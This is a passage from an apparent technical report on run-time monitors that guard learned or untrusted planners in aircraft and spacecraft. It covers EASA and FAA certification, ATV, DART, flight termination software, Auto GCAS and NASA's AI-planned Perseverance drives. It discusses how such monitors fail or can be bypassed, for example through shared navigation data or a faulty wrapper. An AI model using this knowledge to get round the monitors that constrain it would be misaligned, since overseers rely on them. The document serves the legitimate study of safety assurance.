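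Even at Level C, developers must provide what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must show that their data are accurate and represent the conditions in which the network will operate. They must also test the network on data kept apart from training and show that small disturbances to its inputs do not disrupt its performance. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Developers must record how they produced each version of the network and show that the one on the aircraft still behaves like the one they trained.

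A monitor can help if some of this evidence is missing. EASA acknowledges that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and its framework includes measures to reduce the remaining risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. Credit for a monitor would then make up for gaps in the evidence at a given level, whereas ARP4754A's method changes the level itself.

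Issue 02 also classifies AI systems by how much decision-making people hand over to them. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority to make and carry out decisions, with a person monitoring from a distance or with nobody involved. These levels are separate from the lettered assurance levels and depend on the role people play, not on software checks. A planner that flies an aircraft with nobody on board or overseeing it is therefore part of a Level 3 system, even if an authority mechanism checks every command. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

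EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of the Act. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan reports that it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which leaves out a planner that acts alone. Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

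*Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article in the training press, reports EASA as saying that the amount of assurance will depend on a system's authority and its effect on safety. The proposal initially limits how critical a system can be and does not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. On that description, a monitor could reduce the demands on a planner only if the ordinary safety assessment found that the planner could now do less harm, and the size of the reduction would not be fixed in advance.

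In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, so it is the first issue to cover a learned planner that flies without a person overseeing it in real time. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. An authority mechanism might form part of such a system, but EASA expects the system to emulate a human overseer, which requires much more than checking a keep-out zone.

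The other idea is credit for a "net safety benefit". According to the essay, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, if an EASA board agrees. The credit is for the AI's safety benefit, not for the monitor that restrains it. The reduction could not go below a set minimum and would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would probably not help a planner whose mistakes could destroy an aircraft.

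EASA already accepts a principle close to the division for AI tools that companies use on the ground. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An authority mechanism verifies much less, checking that a route avoids the ground but not that the route is a good one, so the concession would not automatically extend to a planner in flight.

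### An unfinished standard and a cautious FAA

Even if a regulator agrees that a mechanism lowers a learned planner to Level C, the planner's developers still need a way to meet Level C. The draft standard ED-324 is supposed to provide one. Its first issue will cover learned components up to Level C that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

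The draft does not set how much credit developers get for a monitor. They assign levels through the existing system standards, then apply ED-324 to the learned component. A planner that ARP4754A allows at Level C should therefore be within ED-324's scope. However, SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in August 2025 that nobody may use the standard if the hazard assessment outcome for the component is higher than Level C. A hazard assessment grades the effects of failures, while a component's level also depends on the design around it. If the limit applies to the hazard, a planner that could contribute to a catastrophe is out of scope however it is protected. If the limit applies to the component's level, a planner is in scope when the design around it lowers its level to C. The final text needs to specify which applies.

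The FAA has proceeded one project at a time. In its roadmap, the agency proposes starting with functions that can do little harm. In 2024, it thought agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. It gave run-time assurance no fixed credit in the roadmap because the technique was still a research topic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the neural network Collins Aerospace and the FAA used as a Level D trial also got no relief for being part of a larger system. That case reveals little about a mechanism's value, though, because the network only advises a pilot and was already at Level D.

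*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report published in June, has not changed this. It covers a project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It assesses run-time assurance, together with contingency management (planning what a vehicle does when something goes wrong), as one way of reducing risk, and recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. These findings are for the agency to consider, and an applicant cannot use them to claim a lower level.

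### Whether the learned part needs assurance of its own

These details reflect a disagreement about where the evidence for safety should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and put the effort into guarding them. The proof for the recoverable set supports this approach because it holds for any proposer. The evidence for a small monitor is also far stronger than any that exists for a large network. EASA says it limits learned components partly because there are no accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives. A company might make its aircraft safer by spending a year on the mechanism that guards its network instead of gathering weak evidence about the network.

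People who want the learned part itself assured can reply that the mechanism prevents only the harms its safety rule covers. A planner could keep an aircraft clear of every hill and still choose routes that leave it short of fuel in bad weather. It could also trigger so many refusals that the recovery function flies the aircraft most of the time. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a different objection, telling Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. A monitor doesn't resolve this objection, because it can stop a bad command without showing why the planner proposed it.

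How much of the safety claim can rest on the monitor depends largely on whether the planner can cause serious harm without breaking the monitor's rule. The inspection spacecraft's planner can waste propellant or fail to take its pictures, but it can hardly hurt anyone, so nearly all of the claim can rest on the monitor. An uncrewed airliner needs its planner to manage fuel, weather and a safe arrival, and no short rule covers all of that. ARP4754A handles this difference sensibly by tying the planner's development assurance level to the effect of losing the planner.

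The Level C floor is harder to justify in this way, because it applies even when losing the planner would have only minor effects. The best argument for it is that the mechanism may be faulty, in which case the proposer has to be fairly reliable too. But completing the Level C objectives would not show that a network errs rarely enough, because an assurance level is not a failure rate. A long run of realistic testing without a dangerous error would be more direct evidence.

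Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar concern from the FAA, which objects that the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network that results. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the range of conditions that its data cover, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. An error rate for the proposer, measured under those requirements, would give reviewers the figure that the probability argument needs and that an assurance level cannot supply.

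## Spacecraft and launch vehicles that use the division

Space agencies began flying monitors without waiting for regulators to settle how much credit to give them. In 2008, nine years before ASTM published the first edition of its standard, ESA flew an uncrewed cargo ship with a complete authority mechanism on board. American rockets have carried one since 2017, though it can only destroy the vehicle. Probes and rovers use looser forms of the division, in which people do much of the checking before a command leaves Earth.

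### The safety computer on the Automated Transfer Vehicle

ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) carried supplies to the International Space Station and docked by itself. It weighed 20.7 tonnes, enough to damage the station severely, and had to remain safe for the crew even after two onboard failures. According to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006), the vehicle carried about a million lines of code. Roughly half ran on the main computer, three identical machines that monitored each other and flew the approach.

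The authority mechanism was a separate computer called the Monitoring and Safing Unit, with only 15,000 lines of software. According to ESA, it tracked ATV's speed, distance and angle of approach, and compared the approach with a corridor programmed in advance. If ATV became unsafe or the main computer failed, the unit would cut off the main system and fire thrusters to back the vehicle away from the station. It would then turn the vehicle towards the Sun so that the solar panels could keep it powered. Controllers in Toulouse and astronauts on the station could also order this retreat.

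The unit had its own sensors, thrusters, batteries, computers and software, and shared only propellant with the main system. If the main computer misread the station's position, the unit could still check the approach against a separate measurement. The propellant remained a possible common cause of failure, because the main computer could fire its thrusters too often and leave too little for the retreat.

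The unit contained two identical computers, each ready to take over from the other. As on Ariane 5, a mistake in their shared software could disable both, so ESA developed the software under its strictest category, A, which it had never applied before.

The developer, EADS Space Transportation, modelled the software's logic in SCADE, a tool for inspecting and verifying such designs. The program ran in 100-millisecond steps, and all its parts used the same data within each step, which made its behaviour repeatable and easier to test. Engineers analysed every line for numerical stability and ran the program on a computer like the flight computer. A Danish company, Rovsing, independently verified and validated the software. It was involved from the beginning, joined the major reviews and ran its own tests at its own facility. The software also withstood further stress tests intended only to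 break it.

An ESA engineer said that the tests had reproduced all the conditions the software might face, which can only mean all the conditions the engineers had foreseen. This level of scrutiny was feasible only because the program was small, at 15,000 lines. About a dozen specialists worked on it from 2001 to early 2006, which is about 60 person-years if they all worked full time.

The recovery function also had to work in orbit, so it was tested there on 14 March 2008, three weeks before the first ATV docked. The safety unit shut down the main system and fired its thrusters for 200 seconds. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that everything worked and that controllers then brought the main computers back. A problem during the test would have made the spacecraft very difficult to recover. The test took place far from the station, so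 it covered the handover and the retreat but not the monitor's ability to recognise a bad approach at close range.

ESA flew five ATVs between 2008 and 2014. All of them docked, and the safety unit never had to force a retreat. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a vehicle that failed on 45% of its approaches would still have a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. They are even weaker evidence for the safety unit, which never faced a real emergency. Confidence in it still rests on its small size, its separate equipment, the tests and one demonstration.

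### DART and its shared navigation data

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) had a similar task but no such separation. The $110 million spacecraft launched on 15 April 2005 to spend a day manoeuvring around MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite. It hit the satellite instead, and the mission ended in less than 11 hours, SpaceNews reported.

The trouble began when DART's measured position didn't match its expected position. The computer detected an error in its velocity, reset itself and then detected the same error again. According to *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap*, the software setting that controlled how much weight the spacecraft gave to its estimates and measurements was too high for the error to die out. The thrusters kept firing in response to the wrong data. Berardelli (2006) reports in *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft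 Mishap* that this used up the nitrogen gas DART needed for manoeuvring.

DART then missed its last waypoint before the satellite, by less than 2 m. Passing through it would have given the spacecraft accurate range data. Without that data, DART could steer towards MUBLCOM but could not measure its closing speed.

DART had a working collision-avoidance function, which triggered 83 seconds before impact, according to Via Satellite (2006). That should have been enough time, since DART was closing at about 1.5 m/s when it hit, and even the inspection spacecraft's weak thrusters could stop from that speed in 75 seconds and 56 m. But *Lots of little errors* (2006) recounts from the investigation that the function was ineffective because it took its data from the same navigation source as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, this data placed the satellite 130 m away and receding.

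The investigators blamed unanticipated navigation errors and inadequate review of the design. Their chairman said the rendezvous would have succeeded if any one of the causes had been absent. However, the shared data source was especially important because it disabled the protection that was supposed to work when the other causes combined.

Small spacecraft often cannot carry a second set of sensors and thrusters. *Safety Concept of Proximity Operations in Low Earth Orbit* (Borelli, Gaias and colleagues, 2025) describes SpEye, an Italian spacecraft, small enough to carry by hand, that will inspect the vehicle that released it. Its onboard safety system relies on the ordinary navigation estimate in real time. A separate estimate for checking the spacecraft's health arrives only after a delay.

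SpEye's designers compensate by choosing safer paths. For most of the mission, the spacecraft will follow loops around its target that would not lead to a collision if its thrusters stopped working. The safety system predicts how the spacecraft would drift without thrust, far enough ahead to give ground controllers at least two chances to intervene. For close approaches, it also calculates how the uncertainty in position grows and raises an alarm if the target's keep-out zone comes within three standard deviations of the predicted position.

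This protects against errors of the size that the navigation software predicts. It would not necessarily protect against a steady error that the software did not account for, which was DART's problem. SpEye also has to leave its safe loops for the final approach to 10 m, where it has the least room for a navigation error.

### Three layers of flight termination software

A rocket that leaves its corridor cannot back away, so the usual recovery function is to detonate charges that tear open its tanks. For decades, a range safety officer watched the flight and decided whether to destroy the rocket. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds.

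In autonomous flight termination, the proposer is effectively the whole rocket, including its guidance software. The authority mechanism is a separate unit that tracks the flight and can destroy the vehicle but cannot steer it. In 2024, the US Space Force had approved only one such system for general use, according to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024). Its software has three layers:

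| Layer | Purpose | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) | Calculates impact points, evaluates rules and decides whether to issue a command | With each new release |
| Wrapper | Connects the core to a particular vehicle's sensors, clock and firing circuits | When that equipment changes |
| Mission data | Contains the boundaries, rules and time limits | For each mission |

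NASA, the Air Force and DARPA developed the core so that companies could reuse it. Reviewers can examine it once, then concentrate on each vehicle's wrapper and the mission data. The core cannot destroy anything by itself, however. Cherry and Russett, in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*, list the wrapper's duties, which include running the core at regular intervals, reading its decision and taking the appropriate action. A wrapper that supplied old sensor data or ignored a destruct command would make even a perfect core ineffective. By Anderson's reasoning about bypasses, the wrapper is therefore part of the authority mechanism and needs the same scrutiny as the core.

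### A destruct line, step by step

Suppose a rocket is 30 km up, climbing at 800 m/s and heading out to sea at 1,000 m/s. A destruct line runs parallel to its planned track, 20 km to one side, and a town lies beyond the line. The rocket has three tracking sensors. The figures are invented, but the steps follow Cherry and Russett's account of the newer releases.

The software first checks each sensor's data. A filter rejects values that are not proper numbers or that lie outside set limits for time, position and speed. The rule about the destruct line also specifies when a sensor's data are invalid, for example because they are too old. The software then leaves that sensor out of the vote.

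For each remaining sensor, the core predicts where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at once. Without air resistance or the Earth's curvature, this rocket would fall for about 195 seconds and land 195 km further out to sea. If a stuck engine nozzle accelerates it sideways at 10 m/s², the rocket moves only 500 m sideways in the next 10 seconds, but its predicted impact point moves 20 km and reaches the line. If a person then took three to five seconds to react, the impact point would move another 6 to 10 km. The newest release can also account for drag and wind, which makes the prediction more realistic but slower to calculate.

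Each valid sensor then votes on whether the predicted impact point is beyond the line. The majority decides if there are at least three valid sensors; otherwise, the people who write the mission rules choose what happens. The table shows some of their options and the chance of each kind of mistake, assuming that each sensor is wrong one time in 1,000 and that the errors are independent.

| Valid sensors | Rule | Wrongly votes to destroy | Wrongly votes to continue |
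|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Majority | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Two | Destroy if either votes to | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two | Destroy only if both vote to | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| One | Follow that sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rules can also specify a fixed answer for when only one or two sensors are providing data, and they must specify one for when none are. Destroying a rocket as soon as its data disappear could waste a healthy vehicle, but letting it fly indefinitely could endanger people. The newest release therefore includes a "green time" rule, which limits how long a rocket may fly without data based on where it was when the data were lost. The table's assumption of independence is also optimistic, since interference could disrupt several satellite-navigation receivers at once.

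Setting off the charges takes more than one vote. The core adds to a timer on every cycle when the vote is to destroy and subtracts from it on every cycle when it is not. As the timer rises, the command moves from "off" to "ready" and then to "activate". If the core runs ten times a second and activation needs 0.5 seconds on the timer, five consecutive votes to destroy will trigger it. If the fourth vote goes the other way, activation takes 0.7 seconds.

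The timer stops a brief sensor fault from destroying the rocket, but the impact point moves about 1.4 km in those 0.7 seconds. The line must therefore be at least that far from anyone it protects, with extra distance to allow for the time the charges take to work and the spread of the debris.

### A core that has doubled in size

The first release of CASS, certified in 2015, has 13,460 lines. The second has 16,229, and the third, whose latest update was certified in June 2026, has 28,632. This growth seems to weaken the case for a small authority mechanism.

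Some of it makes the mission rules simpler, however. In the first release, engineers had to write a separate copy of a rule for each sensor and combine the results in long voting expressions. Later releases copy the rule automatically and have voting built in. Moving this work from the mission data to a core shared by many launches is probably safer, because engineers rewrite the mission data far more often.

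Certification did not remove every error from the first release. If a rocket's predicted impact point crossed the 180° meridian, the software could report a longitude of 181° instead of −179°. Both values describe the same place, but a rule that compared the longitude with a limit could give the wrong result. Another error could produce invalid results when a rule used the same data table more than once. The Space Force offers corrected code for the first release, but a company that uses the corrected code must get the software certified again.

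Cherry and Russett recommend the third release, partly because it corrects such faults. It can also use data from the rocket to detect events such as engine ignition sooner. This gives the mechanism better information but makes it less independent of the rocket it monitors, so a rule that uses the data should still work if the data are wrong.

### Why crewed rockets need different defaults

On an uncrewed rocket, the worst mistake is failing to destroy a vehicle heading for a town. Engineers therefore install two termination units, either of which can fire the charges. If each unit fails to fire when needed one time in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million. But the second unit also doubles the risk of firing by mistake, for example from once in 10,000 flights to once in 5,000.

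That is a reasonable trade if a mistake would destroy only a rocket and its cargo. With people on board, a mistaken firing could kill the crew before their escape system could carry them away. NASA (2023) warns that adding units cannot solve this problem, and that each unit needs its own protection against accidental firing.

The usual protection is a series of switches, all of which must close before current reaches the charges. Space Force rules allow one of these, the arming switch, to be in ground equipment, because its purpose is to protect workers at the launch pad. The rules also do not require anyone to monitor the firing switches in flight. If one fails unnoticed, the next failure could set off the charges. For crewed flights, NASA wants the system to arm only when firing is imminent, and the circuit to withstand two faults without firing.

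Prokop's 2024 NASA bulletin explains that the software in uncrewed systems also generally favours destruction over doing nothing after an internal fault, even at the level of individual software units. Many unrecoverable errors can therefore lead directly to the loss of the rocket. A crewed system must withstand at least one such fault. It may also have to delay the explosion while the crew escapes, and its designers must decide whether a person can override it.

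NASA made a similar trade-off explicit for the Space Launch System, its rocket for sending crews to the Moon. The rocket's fault management has more than 200 algorithms. According to *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, engineers estimated how many crew losses each abort algorithm would prevent and compared this with the risk of losing a mission because the algorithm acted wrongly. They had to do this across more than 1,600 failure scenarios.

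### Falcon 9 and Starship

SpaceX first ran its autonomous termination system in shadow mode on 13 Falcon 9 flights, according to Prokop and colleagues. It made decisions but could not act on them, while the traditional system protected the public. The autonomous system first flew as the primary system on 19 February 2017, and every Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy has used it since.

Shadow flights are a good way to find wrongful refusals without losing rockets. But even 13 flights without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system would wrongly destroy a healthy rocket on fewer than about 21% of flights. Five hundred such flights would lower that limit to 0.6%. Rockets that stay on course provide almost no evidence about whether the system would catch one that did not. The system's design calls for 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that directly would take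 about 3,000 successful firings, so engineers have to rely on component tests and simulations instead.

SpaceX estimates that the autonomous flight termination system halves its range-related costs. The system also allows several boosters to return at once and can keep working when a rocket is beyond the view of ground stations. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Flight Termination System* page, launch companies on both coasts had to switch to autonomous systems by 1 October 2025.

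The first flight of SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, on 20 April 2023 exposed a weakness that no software check would have found. Fortune (2023) reported that leaking propellant caused fires that eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer. The rocket lost altitude and began to tumble. Its autonomous system issued a destruct command and, according to a SpaceX statement that Tesla Oracle reprinted, "fired all detonators as expected". But the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds after the command before it broke up, probably with help from the atmosphere.

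The monitor had decided correctly and the command had reached the charges, but the charges were too weak for the vehicle. The mechanism's contract assumed that firing them would break up the rocket promptly, which was false for Starship. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but O'Callaghan quotes engineers who feared what the same delay could do soon after lift-off, when the rocket is still near people.

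The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it before the next launch, in November 2023. According to MyRGV's report on the FAA's findings, the upper stage's engines shut down early on that flight after another communication failure, and the termination system triggered under its safety rules.

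### Safe mode and checks on planned commands

Most probes far from Earth have a recovery function called safe mode. When the onboard software detects a serious fault, it stops the planned work, turns off nonessential equipment, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Unlike the monitor in the keep-out example, safe mode usually reacts to faults in the spacecraft instead of predicting where a proposed command will lead. This works well in empty space, where there is little to hit and controllers can take days to find the cause.

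Stopping can do more harm when the mission depends on a single moment. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and the spacecraft entered safe mode. Controllers restored normal operations in three days. A similar stop during the flyby would have wasted a nine-year journey, so the team had programmed the probe to recover from faults during that period and continue its observations without entering safe mode.

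Safe mode and a simple off switch also let NASA try a much more ambitious planner. In May 1999, the agency gave Remote Agent temporary control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers sent it goals, and the software worked out a plan, carried it out and diagnosed faults. A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could turn the experiment off.

Controllers had to stop the experiment on the second day, when Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, an error that ground tests had not revealed. The probe was not harmed, and a shorter run later that week met the remaining goals. Before the flight, NASA researchers had used a model checker on one part of the program and found five errors of this general kind. The error in flight closely resembled one of those five but was in a part they had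 not checked.

A monitor that only inspects proposed commands would have missed this failure, because the needed command never came. It would also need a rule about time, such as a limit on how long the engine may run without a new instruction.

Later missions gave onboard software narrower jobs. Prokop and colleagues describe AEGIS, which chose interesting rocks for the Mars rovers Opportunity and Curiosity to examine after a drive. On Curiosity, it could also aim a laser. Choosing the wrong rock would waste a measurement, but the software also had to avoid pointing the camera at the Sun or firing the laser at the rover. AEGIS ran these safety checks itself rather than relying on the rover to catch its mistakes. Engineers introduced it in stages, letting it complete a few more steps each time.

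NASA had applied the same caution to an image-based system called DIMES, which measured sideways drift as two rovers landed on Mars in 2004. Its requirements allowed it to give a wrong measurement less than 0.1% of the time but to give no measurement up to 10% of the time. The landers could often survive without correcting for drift, so rejecting a doubtful estimate was usually safer than using it. Hakuto-R could not land safely without altitude measurements, but its software rejected its altimeter readings.

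In December 2025, NASA let a general-purpose AI model plan drives for the Perseverance rover. Engineers at the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to Anthropic's model Claude. Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then proposed a route as a series of waypoints and wrote the commands. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

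The model had no direct access to the rover. JPL's engineers reviewed the route and ran the commands through a simulation of the vehicle, which checked more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. They made only small changes. For one narrow stretch, the rover's own cameras showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided the route into finer steps. Perseverance also has navigation software that can map the ground and look for obstacles as the rover drives.

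Unlike the 15,000 lines of code on ATV, this check combined a large simulator with the judgement of experienced rover drivers, and nobody could prove that combination correct. It suited Mars because a parked rover is normally safe and reviewers had hours to work. It also caught a weakness in the route because the reviewers had information that the model lacked. ATV's separate sensors gave its safety computer the same advantage, which DART's collision avoidance did not have. JPL's engineers expected the model to halve their route-planning time, but the time saved depends on how much of each route they still have to work out themselves during review.

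## Aircraft that use the division

A parked rover can wait while engineers check its route, but a fighter diving at the ground may have only seconds left, so its check must be on board and able to act without human approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16s in this way since late 2014. The proposer is the pilot, and even well-trained pilots can faint in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of its F-16 pilot deaths.

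### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). It compares this path, with an allowance for error, with a terrain map stored on board. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground. Just before the path would no longer clear it, the system warns the pilot and, if the pilot does not react, flies the recovery. According to NASA, it returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Because Auto GCAS simulates the recovery function from wherever the aircraft is, it does not need a formula for the whole recoverable set.

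The height that a recovery needs depends heavily on the dive. At a constant speed V, a pull of n times gravity out of a dive at angle γ loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An F-16 diving at 45° and 652 knots would lose about 2,660 feet in a 5g pull, and another 780 feet for each second it first spent rolling level. If it could manage only 4g, the pull alone would take about 3,500 feet. A wrong figure for the aircraft's performance could therefore be as dangerous as a wrong map.

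Hobbs and colleagues describe a real case in which a student pilot fainted during a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to the aviation website Fighter Sweep, Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The pilot woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to impede the pilot, and the third was to avoid collisions, which is the system's purpose. They chose this order because F-16 pilots often fly low deliberately, and a system that kept taking control from them would be dangerous. Pilots would also be tempted to switch it off. Because of this ranking, the system starts its recovery at the last moment, and the developers accepted that it would not prevent every crash. Pilots can also override it.

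In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS flew 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. With 95% confidence, this puts the failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery in conditions like those tests. In service, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

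The count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. Even 12 saves in 12 emergencies would show, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds more than 78% of the time. Still, each save is much stronger evidence than an uneventful flight, because the aircraft would probably have hit the ground otherwise.

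The saves also give a rough estimate of how reliable the pilot is as a proposer. By 2016, the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year for 12 years, pilots needed saving about once in 120,000 hours. A learned planner that made a dangerous error every 1,000 hours would rely on the mechanism 120 times as often, so the same small flaw in the mechanism would cause far more crashes.

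Auto GCAS is in routine military service, but military approval is not the same as civil certification. An air force can weigh the remaining risk against the pilots it expects to save, and its pilots have ejection seats. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Israel will fit it to its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week (2026).

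### Several monitors on one aircraft

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center extended Auto GCAS to other dangers and aircraft in its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). According to NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, the center wanted to move safety-critical functions out of the autonomous software so that the software's adaptable parts could qualify for a lower level of certification. After the FAA heard about the research, ASTM set up the working group behind F3269 to capture this concept, according to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*.

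EVAA has a separate monitor for each danger, including terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and the edge of the permitted airspace. The team judged that several simple monitors would be more robust than one complex one. When a monitor detects a danger, it requests a manoeuvre and grades the consequence. A selector called the Moral Compass chooses the request with the highest-graded consequence, and another program translates it into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot.

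The ranking puts human life above the vehicle and safety above the mission. For a drone, Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes hitting another aircraft as loss of life and hitting the ground as loss of property, so a drone that can't avoid both should avoid the other aircraft. That classification would be wrong for an aircraft with passengers, because hitting the ground would kill them, so engineers have to grade the outcomes for each kind of vehicle and operation.

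EVAA adds a second switch for when the aircraft's own data or equipment deteriorate. With a single switch, which would select either the mission software or a recovery, an emergency such as a forced landing would stop the other monitors from working. The second switch keeps them working, so an aircraft gliding towards a field can still avoid a hill on the way.

The first version began flying on a small drone in May 2017. Its monitors did not coordinate, because the team wanted to see how they would interact. In one test, near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between the route-following software, the boundary monitor and the ground-collision monitor. Skoog presents this as a successful resolution of conflicting monitors but does not report how many attempts were made or how many failed.

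The team planned to fly the second version on a larger drone with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet, but the pandemic stopped the flight tests, so it used simulators instead. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions far more often than proposed standards for small drones would require. In rural and wilderness areas, it chose emergency landing sites at least as safe as those chosen by a human pilot who could see the drone. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulators, which include only the wind, sensor errors and aircraft behaviour that their developers modelled.

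Skoog has since left NASA and is working on a successor with Shield AI, a company that makes autonomy software for military aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the company's own account, describes three sets of flights in 2025. On a Cessna, the ground-collision monitor only sounded a warning. On a radio-controlled aircraft, the autonomy software planned a path into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened. On a third aircraft, the combined monitors found a climbing left turn that avoided both the terrain and traffic on the right. NASA and Shield AI have tested these systems, but no regulator has certified them for general use.

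### NASA's independent monitor for a commercial autopilot

NASA's Langley Research Center tried the division on a drone with eight motors and an ordinary commercial autopilot. The autopilot was the proposer, since nobody had assured its software to the level the safety task required. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe a separate computer that watched for several hazards:

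| Hazard | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building or tree | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much position error | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Edge of the permitted area | The drone would cross it if it lost all power | Land immediately |
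| Loss of control over people | Likelihood and expected harm are both high enough | Land immediately or at an assigned place |

If several hazards arose together, landing immediately took priority over flying to an assigned place, which took priority over hovering. The team used formal methods tools to build another monitor, which checked that the autopilot could carry out the chosen response. For example, it would not allow a hover if the navigation data were bad.

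In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the computer recorded what it would have done but could not command the autopilot. It was able to command the autopilot in another 54 flights, up to October 2023. On one of these, it ordered the aircraft to hover twice, fly to a landing place once and land immediately once. On another, it responded correctly to six hazards, and the autopilot's own protection handled a seventh, a weak radio signal. Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost at once and as expected "in almost all cases".

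The flights were safe to run because the buildings and crowds were simulated. The flights tested whether the software chose the intended response, but not whether that response would have kept people safe. During one flight, the computer commanded an immediate landing while the drone was between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd, and the pilot took over within seconds. With real people below, a controlled descent might still have been better than risking a fall, but the tests did not examine what happened after the autopilot changed mode.

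The 50-foot limit was also the same at every speed. If the drone took half a second to react and braked at 3 m/s², 50 feet would be enough only up to about 8 m/s. A faster drone would hit the building even if the monitor worked as designed.

A more basic gap is that the recovery functions were less independent than the monitor, because they were modes of the commercial autopilot. If the autopilot lost control of the aircraft, the separate computer could only command the same faulty autopilot to land. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller. NASA tested this system for research and did not certify it.

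### Learned networks on the taxiway

Taxiing is a convenient first task for a learned system because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

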